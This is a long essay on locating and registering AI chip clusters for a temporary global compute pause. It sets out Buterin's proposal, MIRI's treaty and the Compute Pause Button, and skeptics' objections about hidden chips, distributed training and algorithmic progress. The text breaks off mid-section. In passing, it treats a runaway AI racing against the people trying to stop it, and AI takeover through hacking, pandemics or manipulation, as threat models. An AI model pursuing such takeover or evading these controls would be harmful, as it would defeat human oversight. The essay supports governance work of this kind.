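# Locating and registering large AI clusters for a temporary global compute pause

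## The proposal and the arithmetic of a 90 percent cut

A global compute pause is a proposed emergency measure in which governments would temporarily switch off most of the world's hardware for training and running artificial intelligence, so that people could prepare for a technology that had become dangerous. People who want to restrain AI favor limiting compute, or processing power, because it sits in physical machines, which inspectors can count, unlike ideas or code. A pause would require knowing where the machines are and being able to stop them.

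Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, quantified the idea in a January 2025 essay, *d/acc: one year later*. The abbreviation stands for defensive, decentralized acceleration, a philosophy that favors speeding up technology while prioritizing technologies that protect people over those that help attackers. It also holds that this protection should not come from giving more power to a central authority.

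### What Buterin proposed

A worldwide off switch fits oddly with that philosophy, and Buterin came to it in response to an objection. Critics in the AI safety community had told him that human-level AI might be three years away and superintelligence another three. They argued that this was too soon for defensive technology to mature, so someone would also have to slow the dangerous work down. Buterin's first answer is legal liability for AI users, for the companies that build and deploy AI, and perhaps for the owners of any equipment that an AI hijacks. He concedes that liability does not reach militaries, which he considers the most likely to cause a catastrophe.

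The pause is his fallback if he became convinced that liability was too weak. The world would be able to cut available compute by roughly 90 to 99 percent for one to two years at a critical moment. He expects this capability to do developers little harm while it remains unused until then. He points to existing proposals to register AI hardware and verify its location as ways to achieve this, and sketches a stricter variant in which chips need weekly signatures to keep running.

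He calls this a soft pause. It is soft because it covers only AI chips in large installations, not laptops or other consumer machines, and because it aims for a cut of 90 to 99 percent rather than a total one. He argues that stopping short of a total cut would avoid putting kill switches in home computers and coercing small countries.

Buterin favors limiting hardware over regulating models, the approach most lawmakers had taken, because rules about models can miss new developments. His example is SB-1047, a California bill that applied to models costing more than $100 million to train. Soon afterwards, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a leading model for about $6 million, and OpenAI's o1 shifted much of the cost from building a model to running it. A limit on total compute would have covered both developments.

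Buterin gives two reasons for wanting the cut. The first is to gain time to prepare, because he thinks a year of "wartime mode" could be worth a hundred years of complacent work. A pause for that purpose could take some weeks to come into force. The second is that a tenfold to hundredfold reduction in compute might decide a fast-moving struggle between a runaway AI and the people trying to stop it. Weeks would be far too slow in that case, and the compute that matters most is whatever the AI is already running on. Buterin does not separate the two cases. He says the scheme is a stopgap, since a task that needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop five years later.

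### Measuring compute

AI compute is used for training and inference. Training produces or changes a model by adjusting its numerical parameters until it performs well on the training data. Inference runs a finished model, as when a chatbot answers a question. Large jobs of either kind need a cluster, which is a set of chips networked to work together on one job.

A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication, and a count of FLOP gives the size of a job. FLOP/s, operations per second, gives the speed of a machine. The two differ as miles differ from miles per hour, and a formula joins them:

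operations = number of chips × effective speed per chip × time

A cluster of 1,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second can do 10¹⁸ per second, so a job of 10²⁴ FLOP takes a million seconds, or about 12 days. With a tenth of the chips, the same job takes about 116 days. A 90 percent cut in compute therefore makes jobs take ten times as long but does not rule them out. A job that took less than a month before the cut could still finish within a one-year pause.

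Chips differ a great deal in speed, so the research institute Epoch AI converts them all into H100-equivalents, or H100e. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* defines a chip's H100e as its peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic (a coarse number format now common in AI) divided by that of Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Google's TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100e, and Nvidia's older A100 as roughly a third of one.

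Nvidia rates the H100 at a peak of about 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second, but chips run slower in practice, so the example above assumes half that speed. For inference, Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) fitted a theoretical model to 111 benchmark runs and estimated that chips reach 65 percent of their rated arithmetic speed, but only 30 percent of their rated speed for moving data to and from memory. The memory figure often matters more because a language model writes its answer one word fragment at a time, and the chips must read the model's parameters from memory again for each fragment, which leaves much of their arithmetic capacity idle.

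Operators who lost most of their chips under a pause would work the rest harder. If they raised the chips' effective speed from 50 to 65 percent of their rated speed, a tenth of the hardware would do 13 percent of the earlier work.

### How much there is

*Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* (Epoch AI, January 2026) put the world's cumulative stock of AI chips at more than 15 million H100e. Those chips would draw over 10 gigawatts before cooling and other overheads, about twice the average consumption of New York City. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (Josh You, Epoch AI, May 2026) gives a figure of around 20 million. That figure probably describes the turn of the year, because *The State of AI Compute* (Gennaro Cuofano, 2026) gives 21.3 million for the last quarter of 2025.

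These figures are estimates based on company accounts, analysts' reports and news stories. Epoch AI covers dedicated AI chips from five designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei), which leaves out smaller makers and the graphics cards in gaming computers. It counts chips on delivery, though some are installed in a data center only months later, and it does not subtract retired chips. Most of its 90 percent confidence intervals range from about two-thirds to one and a half times the central estimate. The estimates are most reliable for Nvidia and least reliable for Amazon.

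A register would list physical chips rather than H100e. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, the five designers had shipped roughly 20 million chips by late 2025, which was nearly the same as the number of H100e. The two counts will diverge because each new generation of chip equals more H100e.

The stock of AI compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip production*, but growth has slowed somewhat. Jason Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (November 2026) found that total compute grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. The compute sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after a surge of roughly sixfold in 2023, as Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You reported in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026). If sales keep growing at that pace, the stock's growth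 will also approach 2.5-fold a year, since recent chips make up most of the stock. Epoch AI sees hints of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations.

At a growth rate of 2.6-fold a year, the 20 million H100e at the end of 2025 would become a little under 50 million by December 2026. This extrapolation could easily be off by ten million or more.

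### What the target demands

To idle a chip, an authority first has to know about it. The instrument for that is a register, an official record of who holds which AI chips and where. The cut that a pause achieves is then a product:

cut = share of world compute on the register × share of registered compute that goes idle

Coverage and compliance multiply, so if a register covers 90 percent of the world's compute and the owners of 90 percent of that compute comply, the pause cuts the total by at most 81 percent. At least 19 percent keeps running, nearly twice the 10 percent that the target allows.

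| On the register | Of that, idle | Cut achieved | Compute falls by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 81% | 5 |
| 95% | 95% | 90% | 10 |
| 99% | 95% | 94% | 17 |
| 99% | 99% | 98% | 50 |
| 99.5% | 99.5% | 99% | 100 |

Registering 95 percent of compute and shutting down 95 percent of what is registered would only just reach the bottom of Buterin's range. Reaching the top would allow an error of about half a percent at each step. The cut also can't exceed the share of compute that is registered, however thorough the checks at registered sites. According to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*, the five largest cloud and internet companies owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Shutting down every chip they own would reduce the total by a factor of about 3.4.

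A 90 percent cut leaves 10 percent of compute running during the pause, known as residual compute. If the register covers 95 percent of all compute, the unregistered 5 percent uses half of this allowance. The other half, equal to about one registered chip in nineteen, must cover every use that governments permit and every owner who refuses or stalls. On the extrapolated stock of late 2026, the whole allowance is about 5 million H100e. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest known AI data center, holds 1.5 million, so exempting it would use nearly a third of the allowance. Under a 99 percent cut, the allowance for the entire world would be a third of Colossus 2's capacity.

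The 10 percent left after the cut would still be a large amount of compute. By the formula above, 5 million H100e at an effective 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each could finish in a little over three minutes a job that takes 1,000 such chips 12 days. Nobody could do this in practice, because the remaining chips would be scattered among many owners, most of them using their chips for something else. But the percentage alone is a poor guide to safety, because 5 million H100e spread across hospitals and university departments is very different from 5 million under one developer's control.

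Measuring coverage also requires an estimate of the world's total stock. Suppose a register lists 19 million H100e and the authorities believe the world holds 20 million. They would report 95 percent coverage. If the true stock were 22 million, coverage would be 86 percent and a 90 percent cut would be out of reach, although every entry on the register was correct. An error of that size is well within the ranges Epoch AI gives for most of its estimates for individual chips. Errors for different chips partly cancel, so the total should be less uncertain than the individual estimates. Even so, I expect that public sales estimates are too rough to certify the target and that a government would need production records from the manufacturers.

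### How many years a cut undoes

Because the stock grows so quickly, a cut returns it to its level of only a few years earlier. The number of years undone is the logarithm of the cut factor divided by the logarithm of the yearly growth factor. A tenfold cut undoes about 1.9 years at 3.3-fold growth and 2.5 years at 2.5-fold growth, so the same cut undoes more years when growth is slower. A hundredfold cut doubles both figures, to 3.9 and 5 years.

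The sales records support the formula. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates add up to about 1.6 million H100e by the end of 2023 and 2.5 million by the end of March 2024. A tenfold cut from about 20 million at the end of 2025 would have left 2 million, the world's stock in roughly February 2024. That is 1.9 years earlier, which matches the formula's result for 3.3-fold annual growth. AI progress would not necessarily be set back as far as the hardware, because developers would keep the models and methods they had worked out since then.

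The arithmetic so far treats the cut as a single event, but Buterin wants it to last one to two years. He does not say whether the 90 percent refers to the stock of compute on the first day or to the stock as it grows. Suppose factories keep delivering chips and the stock grows 2.5-fold a year. If the authorities keep 90 percent of the growing stock idle, the compute still running will equal 25 percent of the first day's total after one year and 62 percent after two. To keep running compute at 10 percent of the first day's total, they would have to idle 96 percent of the stock after one year and 98.4 percent after two.

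A register that nobody updated would do much worse. If new chips ran freely while the old ones stood idle, the world would be back to its original compute in a little over eight months. This is close to a worst case, since sales would presumably collapse once buyers expected their purchases to sit idle, but it shows why new chips must be registered as they leave the factory. Even registered chips could pile up in idle data centers. If growth continued unchanged for two years, more than six times as much compute would be available when the pause ended as when it began.

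## The case that large AI clusters can be found and switched off

A 90 percent cut would require governments to find nearly all the chips and get nearly all their owners to comply. Supporters think governments could do this because AI hardware is unusually easy to control. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) made this case a year before Buterin's essay. It describes compute as detectable, because large installations are conspicuous, and quantifiable, because people can count chips and operations. It also argues that suppliers can withhold compute from a buyer and that its supply chain is very concentrated.

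Two detailed plans followed Buterin's essay in the same year. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) describes a "Compute Pause Button" for stopping training runs above a set size. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) contains a draft treaty to halt progress toward AI that far surpasses people at every mental task. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers think that such an AI, if built with present methods, would probably cause human extinction.

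The case for all three proposals rests on four premises:

1. Advanced AI needs large numbers of specialized chips.
2. Few companies can make those chips.
3. Sites that hold many of them are hard to hide.
4. A cut does not have to be complete to matter.

If all four hold, cooperating governments could find most of the world's AI compute and stop it, or at least stop its most dangerous uses.

### What would refute each premise

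**Advanced AI needs many chips.** Scher and colleagues think verification is practical because developing a leading model takes thousands of expensive, specialized chips. Even 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* adds that running a model for large numbers of users (inference) also takes data centers.

A leading model trained on a few dozen chips would refute this case. Scher and colleagues take that possibility seriously, citing an estimate that better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given level of capability to a third each year. At that rate, a job that takes 10,000 chips today would take about 1,100 in two years and about 40 in five. A single invention can also bring a sudden jump. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed about sevenfold. A route to advanced AI other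 than deep learning, the training of large neural networks, might need little hardware from the start.

**Few companies make AI chips or the machines and memory they require**, according to a post by the MIRI Technical Governance Team. US companies, mostly Nvidia, design the vast majority of the chips. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost all the processors, at a couple of plants. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron dominate the market for the fast memory the chips need.

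Relying on concentrated chip production would fail if a country outside the agreement could make AI chips in quantity. China is trying to replicate every step of the supply chain. If it succeeded, the damage would be smaller if China belonged to the coalition, though inspectors would then have a second supply chain to monitor. Concentrated production also helps inspectors track chips only until the first sale. If resellers and smugglers regularly moved chips without a record after that, the factories' records would show how many chips exist but not where they are.

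**Large sites are hard to hide.** According to Epoch AI's figures, an H100e draws roughly 0.7 kilowatts before cooling. A site with 100,000 of them uses about as much electricity as 50,000 American homes, while 16 use about as much as a few electric ovens. Scher and colleagues would look for sites using supply chain records, mandatory reporting, power monitoring, intelligence work, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. They doubt that any government has a large secret facility yet, but think this may change as governments recognize what superintelligence would mean for their security.

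The strongest evidence against the claim that large AI clusters can be found would be a large site that had run for a year or more before outsiders noticed it. The claim could also be true but of little use if a substantial share of the world's chips were in rooms too small to attract attention.

**A cut need not be complete.** Buterin suggests that a tenfold to hundredfold reduction in compute might be enough to beat a runaway AI. Scher and colleagues at MIRI object to reasoning from shares alone, because the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips. If 50,000 chips are enough to train something dangerous, it doesn't help that they are only a thousandth of the world's stock. MIRI's plan can therefore tolerate states that stay outside with few chips, but not a large unmonitored cluster.

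Refuting Buterin's version would require showing that the compute left after a 90 percent cut could still train or run a dangerous system. Running such a system might take far less compute than training it. Scher and colleagues accept that once a system capable of catastrophe exists, governments would have to control inference too. *The Closing Window* (2026), an analysis of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, reaches the same conclusion.

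### Buterin's reasons for acting on hardware

Buterin expects a limit on hardware to keep working as AI methods change. In *d/acc* he argues that AI quality has depended heavily on compute through several generations, especially in the early versions of a new approach. If so, a compute limit would slow a new technique most when it first appears, before engineers have reduced the compute it needs.

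He thinks a power to switch off clusters places little burden on developers while it goes unused. He also values a partial cut because it can spare consumer machines and unwilling small countries, though whether it can spare those countries depends on how much compute they hold.

Buterin also wants the limit to apply to everyone equally. He contrasts this with US export controls, which restrict rivals' access to chips, and with a proposal by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. Aschenbrenner wants the United States to win a decisive lead in AI and then force China to accept a limit on its hardware. Buterin thinks this plan could combine the dangers of a race with those of concentrated power.

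He sees a weakness in relying on legal shutdown orders, because officials who can issue them can also grant exemptions. He expects militaries to be among the first to get them. He is therefore drawn to chips that stop working without regular signatures, which would leave no practical way to spare a favored user. A pause that works through a register and government orders would still allow exemptions.

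### The Compute Pause Button

Buterin wants to cut the world's total compute, whereas Al Ramiah and colleagues want to stop training runs above a threshold. They mention limits common in regulatory proposals, such as 10²⁵ FLOP for a training run and 10²⁰ FLOP/s for a cluster. These two limits do not match, because a cluster running at a hundredth of that speed would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in 116 days, and regulators who policed only clusters above the limit would miss it. As algorithms improve, an expert panel would lower the threshold whenever a model reached a known level of performance with less compute.

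The plan has three "intervention points": technology, traceability and regulation. Chips could count their own operations, need a license to keep running, or refuse to connect to too many other chips. To make hardware traceable from the factory to its user, manufacturers would report production and sales to a global register, each chip would carry an identifier, and cloud companies would check who was renting large amounts of compute. The laws would mainly be export controls and production quotas. Al Ramiah and colleagues compare the three points to a tripod, which is liable to collapse if it loses a leg.

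At each point, authorities would work through a sequence of governance, enforcement and verification. Al Ramiah and colleagues explain it by analogy with taxes:

| Stage | In taxation | For AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | Lawmakers define taxable income and set rates | Governments define which chips count and who may hold them |
| Enforcement | Employers withhold tax and officials collect arrears | Sellers turn away unlicensed buyers and officials seize illicit chips |
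| Verification | Auditors examine past accounts | Inspectors compare the register with factory, customs and data center records |

People would ignore rules that nobody enforced. If nobody verified compliance, owners could cheat in secret. Without clear rules, inspectors would have no standard to check against. Lawmakers can use inspectors' findings to decide which rules to change, and the cycle of rule-making, verification and enforcement then repeats.

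Al Ramiah and colleagues cite arms control treaties as evidence that such a system can work. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 members and a technical agency that inspects their sites. The Chemical Weapons Convention has 193 members, which have destroyed virtually all the stockpiles they declared. These treaties are encouraging precedents for inspection but weaker ones for compliance. In the 1990s nuclear inspectors found discrepancies in North Korea's declarations, yet the country announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and went on to build nuclear weapons. Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that AI chips also pose their own problems, because factories make millions of them a year, people can move them easily, and most have ordinary civilian uses.

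The plan takes most of its mechanisms from an earlier MIRI report, so it organizes MIRI's ideas more than it independently confirms them. Its technical part is the least mature. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reviews the plan along with other international proposals and concludes that they depend on tools that are not yet good enough, such as on-chip metering. Al Ramiah and colleagues themselves expect the most tamper-resistant hardware to take several years of research.

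That gap matters more for their plan than for Buterin's. An inspector can use power consumption to confirm that a data center is idle, without special hardware, but has to know what the chips are doing to confirm that a running data center is not training a forbidden model.

### Why MIRI thinks a coalition would be enough

MIRI's treaty would start with the United States and China, because most frontier development happens there and neither could halt it alone. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. A one-to-two-year pause could be nearly over by then, but a halt of decades would not be, so MIRI needs a way to restrain everyone else.

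The founding members would begin by refusing to export chips, or the equipment to make them, to countries outside the agreement. The MIRI Technical Governance Team considers it virtually impossible for an outside country to produce state-of-the-art AI hardware if the United States, China and their close allies have all joined. Outsiders' existing chips would wear out and become obsolete. Members would also gather their own chips into monitored data centers, which would keep outsiders from secretly renting them over the internet.

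Most countries with many advanced chips depend on the United States or China for trade and technology. The coalition could offer them access to its computing clusters for approved uses and give poorer members financial and technical help. Countries that stayed out would face import bans on their AI services, and possibly sanctions and visa bans. If a country still tried to build superintelligence, members could escalate to cyberattacks and then to seizing or disabling its hardware.

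Unlike Buterin, MIRI would tolerate an unwilling small country only while it stayed far from building superintelligence. MIRI's method is also slow in places, because outsiders' chips would take a decade to lose much of their value. A two-year pause would end before ageing had much effect, so its success depends mainly on how many chips the coalition can locate and control at the start.

The MIRI team calls it vital to the plan that countries with very large numbers of advanced chips join. If such a country preferred sanctions to membership, that would therefore be strong evidence against the argument. A country with few chips could still do harm by attracting researchers and developing algorithms that need less compute, though the team thinks it would take many years to cancel the coalition's advantage this way.

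The founding members would also have to overcome their distrust of each other. Scher and colleagues expect each to assume that the other is hiding chips, so they would let each country check with its own intelligence services instead of relying on voluntary declarations. They conceded in 2025 that neither government was worried enough to sign. Others have since called for a US-Chinese agreement, including the AI Futures Project, a research foundation. Its July 2026 essay proposed a "verified slowdown" that would delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

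### A short emergency cut or a long halt

Buterin wants governments to have the power to pause AI but to keep it in reserve. In December 2025, US Senator Bernie Sanders called for a halt to the construction of large data centers. Buterin replied that it would be better to build a pause button than to slow AI now, Asianet Newsable reported. He later debated Guillaume Verdon, who campaigns for faster AI development as Beff Jezos. Coinlive reported Buterin's view that delaying human-level AI by four years would be worthwhile but delaying it by four hundred would be unacceptable. His essay gives two reasons against delay: technology has done people so much good that delaying it is very harmful, and without totalitarian control, whoever cheats eventually gets ahead.

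Scher and colleagues at MIRI want a halt that lasts until researchers can reliably make advanced AI do what people intend, which they think could take decades. Most chips could keep running during the halt, because people would go on using existing AI systems. Both this plan and Buterin's require governments to find the hardware. Buterin's inspectors would then mainly check that it was off, while MIRI's would have to distinguish permitted inference from forbidden training for as long as the halt lasted.

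The assumption that advanced AI needs many chips is also much less likely to hold during a long halt. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, the compute needed for a given capability would fall about ninefold in two years and about 3.5 billionfold in twenty. A register of large clusters would not catch AI trained on so little compute, so MIRI's proposal would also ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable. Buterin's proposal for a brief cut in compute includes no such ban.

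They also disagree about when to act. Buterin would wait for signs that an AI was starting to act in ways that risked catastrophe. Scher and colleagues reply that nobody can reliably predict when AI will become dangerous, so governments should stop training before it does. If the warning came only after developers had trained a dangerous model, Buterin's cut would still idle most of the chips running it, but anyone with a copy of the model and enough of the remaining chips could start it again.

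## The case that a cut would leak or come too late

Skeptics make four claims against a cut in compute: states would hide chips, developers would move training to small sites, better methods would let developers manage with the chips still running, and no state would idle its own AI industry unless forced to. These claims call for different evidence and different remedies, though people often run them together. For example, a perfect register would rule out hidden chips but would not stop developers from finding better methods.

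Peter Barnett, a MIRI researcher who wants restraint to succeed, has written one of the most thorough accounts of how it could fail. *The Closing Window*, published in August 2026, covers all four claims. It addresses MIRI's ban on large training runs rather than Buterin's cut in total compute, so some of the dangers it describes affect the two plans differently.

### Hidden chips

Barnett points out that governments that foresee a ban have a reason to stockpile chips beforehand, because they could then keep unmonitored AI after the ban takes effect. A pause button would take years of public negotiation, which would give them plenty of notice. Governments may also refuse to let anyone count the chips in their military data centers. Smuggled chips are hard to find partly because they often leave no formal record.

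A deep cut also makes hidden chips more valuable, especially if everyone else complies. Suppose a state conceals 100,000 H100e out of a world stock of 50 million. Before the pause it holds 0.2 percent of the world's compute, a share too small to affect Buterin's target. After a 90 percent cut it holds 2 percent of what is still running, and after a 99 percent cut it holds 20 percent. Even a state that hides nothing has to convince its rivals of that, and they can't inspect a site they don't know about.

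If governments exempted their militaries and the companies that work closely with them, as Buterin expects in *d/acc*, those organizations' chips could use up the 10 percent of computing power left after a 90 percent cut, without anyone hiding chips or breaking a rule.

But most AI computing power still sits in relatively few large data centers, and Barnett thinks new chips are much easier to track than those already sold. For sensitive sites that inspectors can't enter, he suggests satellite images, analysis of power infrastructure and supply chain records. The claim is therefore strongest for chips sold before a register exists, and their number grows with each year of delay.

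### Training at small sites

Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, made an early version of the second claim in *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional in the fall of 2024. He criticized rules that apply only above a set amount of computing, such as the 10²⁶ operations in the Biden administration's executive order on AI. Lawmakers and officials had proposed that data centers check the identity of customers who rent enough compute to train a large model. Ball argued that such a rule would show evaders exactly how to avoid it. They could split the job into pieces, perhaps only three or four, so that no single data center handled a reportable amount.

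Ball wrote that nobody yet knew whether developers could split a job between data centers with different owners or different types of chip, or whether the sites had to be close together. He thought it unlikely that anyone would train leading models on millions of home computers. But he expected the technique to improve because almost everyone in AI would gain from it. Large companies were struggling to get enough power in one place. Most universities had a few hundred chips at best and could pool them. Chinese developers had to make the most of limited hardware because of US export controls.

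The technique did improve. In ordinary training, chips exchange updates several times a second, which is hard to do over long distances. A method called DiLoCo lets each site work alone for longer before the sites merge their results. Within a year of Ball's essay, researchers had used it to train a model with 10 billion parameters, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. That model was substantial but much smaller than a leading one. Microsoft had also signed contracts worth more than $10 billion for fiber-optic links between its data centers, according to Dylan Patel, founder of the research company SemiAnalysis. Barnett notes that leading AI companies and smaller groups were still publishing better methods in 2026.

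Governments would not necessarily lose track of the chips. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study compute governance, told Transformer that such fears were overstated. Only about a dozen companies own enough compute across their combined sites to train a leading model, and a government could follow those companies' chip purchases. A secret network of small data centers would still require a lot of money and conspicuous fiber construction.

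Reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, could weaken this reply. It requires fewer exchanges between chips than earlier stages of training, so developers can spread it over sites that are farther apart and have slower connections. Ege Erdil, an Epoch AI researcher, cautioned in an interview with Transformer that researchers did not yet understand it well.

Ball's argument is stronger against a threshold than against a cut in total compute. If a developer splits a job among four registered data centers, a pause shuts down all four. Splitting helps the developer only if the sites are too small to register or are in countries that refuse to take part. To catch such operations, Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or lowering the size at which monitoring begins. He would also consider asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic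 and assigning the search to intelligence agencies. These measures become more intrusive as the sites get smaller, and he concedes that a competent adversary might disguise the traffic.

### Better methods and copied models

The third claim is that better methods would offset the cut, even if no chips or sites were hidden. Barnett cites estimates that such methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If that continued during a pause, a tenfold cut in compute would lose its effect after about 25 months at the low rate and 7 months at the high one. Progress would probably be slower, because researchers need chips for experiments. Even so, Barnett thinks governments would have to restrict research to hold AI back for more than a few months. Buterin's proposed pause would last at least a year and includes no such restriction.

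Buterin concedes much of the point in *d/acc*. He calls the pause a stopgap with holes, since a laptop will probably be able to do a supercomputer's task five years later. By that estimate, if a two-year pause began when a dangerous capability first appeared, about three years would remain after the pause before the capability reached laptops, which he does not want to control at all.

His five years may be too short for training a model, though too long for running a finished one. Suppose a leading model takes 100,000 H100s to train, and a good laptop is a tenth as fast as one H100. For the laptop to train the same model in the same time, better methods and faster laptops would together have to bring a millionfold improvement. Doing that in five years would take a sixteenfold improvement every year. At threefold a year, it would take more than twelve years.

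The compute needed to run a model of a given ability can fall much faster. Ball put GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, at 1.8 trillion parameters. Eighteen months later, models with 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on a good laptop, matched it on important benchmarks. Small models often do worse outside the benchmarks, so these results overstate how closely they matched GPT-4 overall.

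A cut could also come too late because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. A leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, but Barnett notes that a cluster of only a few can run it. The parameters of the largest open-weight models, which anyone can download, take up about a terabyte. Sixteen H100s have 1.28 terabytes of memory in total, and MIRI's draft treaty would not require owners to declare a cluster of that size. If a dangerous model were no bigger than today's open ones, someone could run it without having to register any chips.

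A government also could not prove that it had deleted such a model. Developers make copies on many chips during training and save more along the way. Barnett calls verified deletion an unsolved problem. Publishing the model would make matters worse, and *Contra Scott on SURA* (Buterin, 2026) defends developers in China and elsewhere who publish their models' weights. A cut would still limit how many copies could run at once, which matters if the danger comes from large numbers of AI agents working together. That limit would matter much less if a single copy could help someone make a biological weapon.

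The value of a stopgap depends on how people use the time. Buterin wants to spend it on defenses against the ways an AI might take over, such as hacking, engineered pandemics and manipulation. *AI pause will likely backfire*, a 2023 essay by Nora Belrose, casts doubt on another use, research into making AI do what people intend. Belrose argues that this research went badly before 2020, when researchers had no capable general-purpose models to study. The comparison is weak for a cut that begins now, because researchers would keep today's models, though they would need a share of the remaining chips to experiment on them.

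### Whether states would stop

The last claim is that governments may be unwilling to make the cut. A government that idles its data centers takes an immediate loss for protection against a danger that many people dispute, and a rival that keeps going may gain a decisive advantage. Barnett expects a cut to become harder as the economy, the armed forces and ordinary people come to depend on AI, and as AI companies gain the political power to resist. MIRI's plan would keep existing models running, but if states did not trust the technology for monitoring running chips, they might have to switch them off, which Barnett regards as a last resort. Buterin's plan would start by switching off most of the world's compute.

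Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, also rejects a pause. He wrote on November 30, 2026 that pausing was "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that he believes developers can build it safely. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project replied the next day in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, much longer than the US lead over China. He would have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that it was serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing its lead.

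Buterin and the blogger Scott Alexander recently had a similar disagreement. Alexander is willing to see the most safety-minded companies race ahead, pause among themselves near the point of danger, and release their AI just before less careful rivals catch up. Buterin objects that this is in practice the same as an openly nationalist race, since both rest on the belief that the good side must get there first. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes a reply in which Alexander says that his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments. The two men differ mainly over what to do if nobody will agree to one. Racing as a precaution could make agreement less likely, because rivals see the racing and not the caution behind it.

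A conditional pause would reduce the disadvantage of going first. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving proposes that a company stop its research into more capable models and resume if others do not follow. He admits in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026) that companies would find such a promise hard to make, because they would have to act on ambiguous evidence about their rivals. A state that idled its data centers would have somewhat clearer evidence, since inspectors can check whether a known site is drawing power, but it would still have to worry about unknown sites.

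Barnett accepts that if persuasion fails, states might in extreme cases have to disrupt a rival's AI development by military means, and that leaders might be unwilling to commit to this. He replies that leaders frightened enough to restrain their own AI would probably also enforce the rules on others. That is plausible when the target is a small country with a few data centers, but much less so when it is the United States or China. Both have nuclear weapons, so a global cut needs their consent. As a precedent for consent, Barnett cites the START treaties, under which Washington and Moscow accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. However, those treaties limited weapons that neither side wanted to use, whereas AI chips are in use and earning money.

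### Erosion and the case for acting early

*The Closing Window* is about how the means of restraint erode over time, which is as much a reason to act early as to give up. Barnett lists 15 ways in which governments could lose them and rates how hard each would be to reverse. The ratings differ sharply across the four claims:

| Skeptics' claim | Closest danger on Barnett's list | Reversing it |
|---|---|---|
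| States will hide chips | Governments cannot track existing hardware | Difficult |
| Training will move to small sites | Distributed training | Difficult |
| Better methods will make the remaining chips enough | Continued algorithmic progress | Almost impossible |
| No state will stop without force | States refuse verification, or nobody enforces the rules | Reversible |

A frightening incident could change leaders' minds within weeks, even though the political obstacle may look the most hopeless today. More efficient training methods are a more lasting obstacle, because researchers can't be made to forget them.

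Barnett sees four trends that could end governments' ability to restrain AI:

- Chips are spreading through smuggling and legal sales. Most are in US data centers, but the number in smaller countries is growing rapidly.
- Distributed training is improving.
- Companies are racing to automate AI research, which would make limits on human researchers far less effective.
- Companies are building ever more capable models, and one of them could prove dangerous when it is already too late to delete every copy.

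He doubts that anyone will recognize the point of no return before passing it, so he wants governments to prepare now by looking for existing stockpiles of chips, cracking down on smuggling, and requiring new chips to prove their location in order to work. He also wants them to steer small buyers toward renting compute over the internet, which keeps the hardware in large data centers. To keep chip production concentrated, he wants them to sell manufacturing equipment only to countries likely to accept inspections later.

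He also wants governments to fund monitoring technology that can tell training from inference and withstand attacks by a state, since current versions are little more than prototypes. He would require AI companies to report their models' capabilities and perhaps to accept resident inspectors like those at American nuclear plants. The United States and China could begin sharing information by telling each other where their major data centers are.

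Finding the chips and keeping production concentrated matter most for Buterin's cut. None of these preparations would slow the improvement in methods, so even if governments finished a register in 2030 that was as accurate as one finished in 2027, each chip missing from it could do more.

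## The case for restricting what chips do instead of switching them off

A shutdown stops chatbots and medical software along with the research that could make AI dangerous. Other people who want to restrain AI would keep the data centers running and limit how much compute companies use for large training runs and AI research. They call this pacing, a term for measures that delay when AI reaches a given level of ability. Some versions are conditional, such as the think tank IFP's proposal to encourage companies to move resources from automated AI research to serving users if that research crosses a danger threshold.

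### What companies would report

Limiting what chips may be used for does little unless someone can check what they are doing. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that AI companies regularly report how they divide their compute among AI research, safety research and serving customers. Independent auditors would check the reports, ideally with government support.

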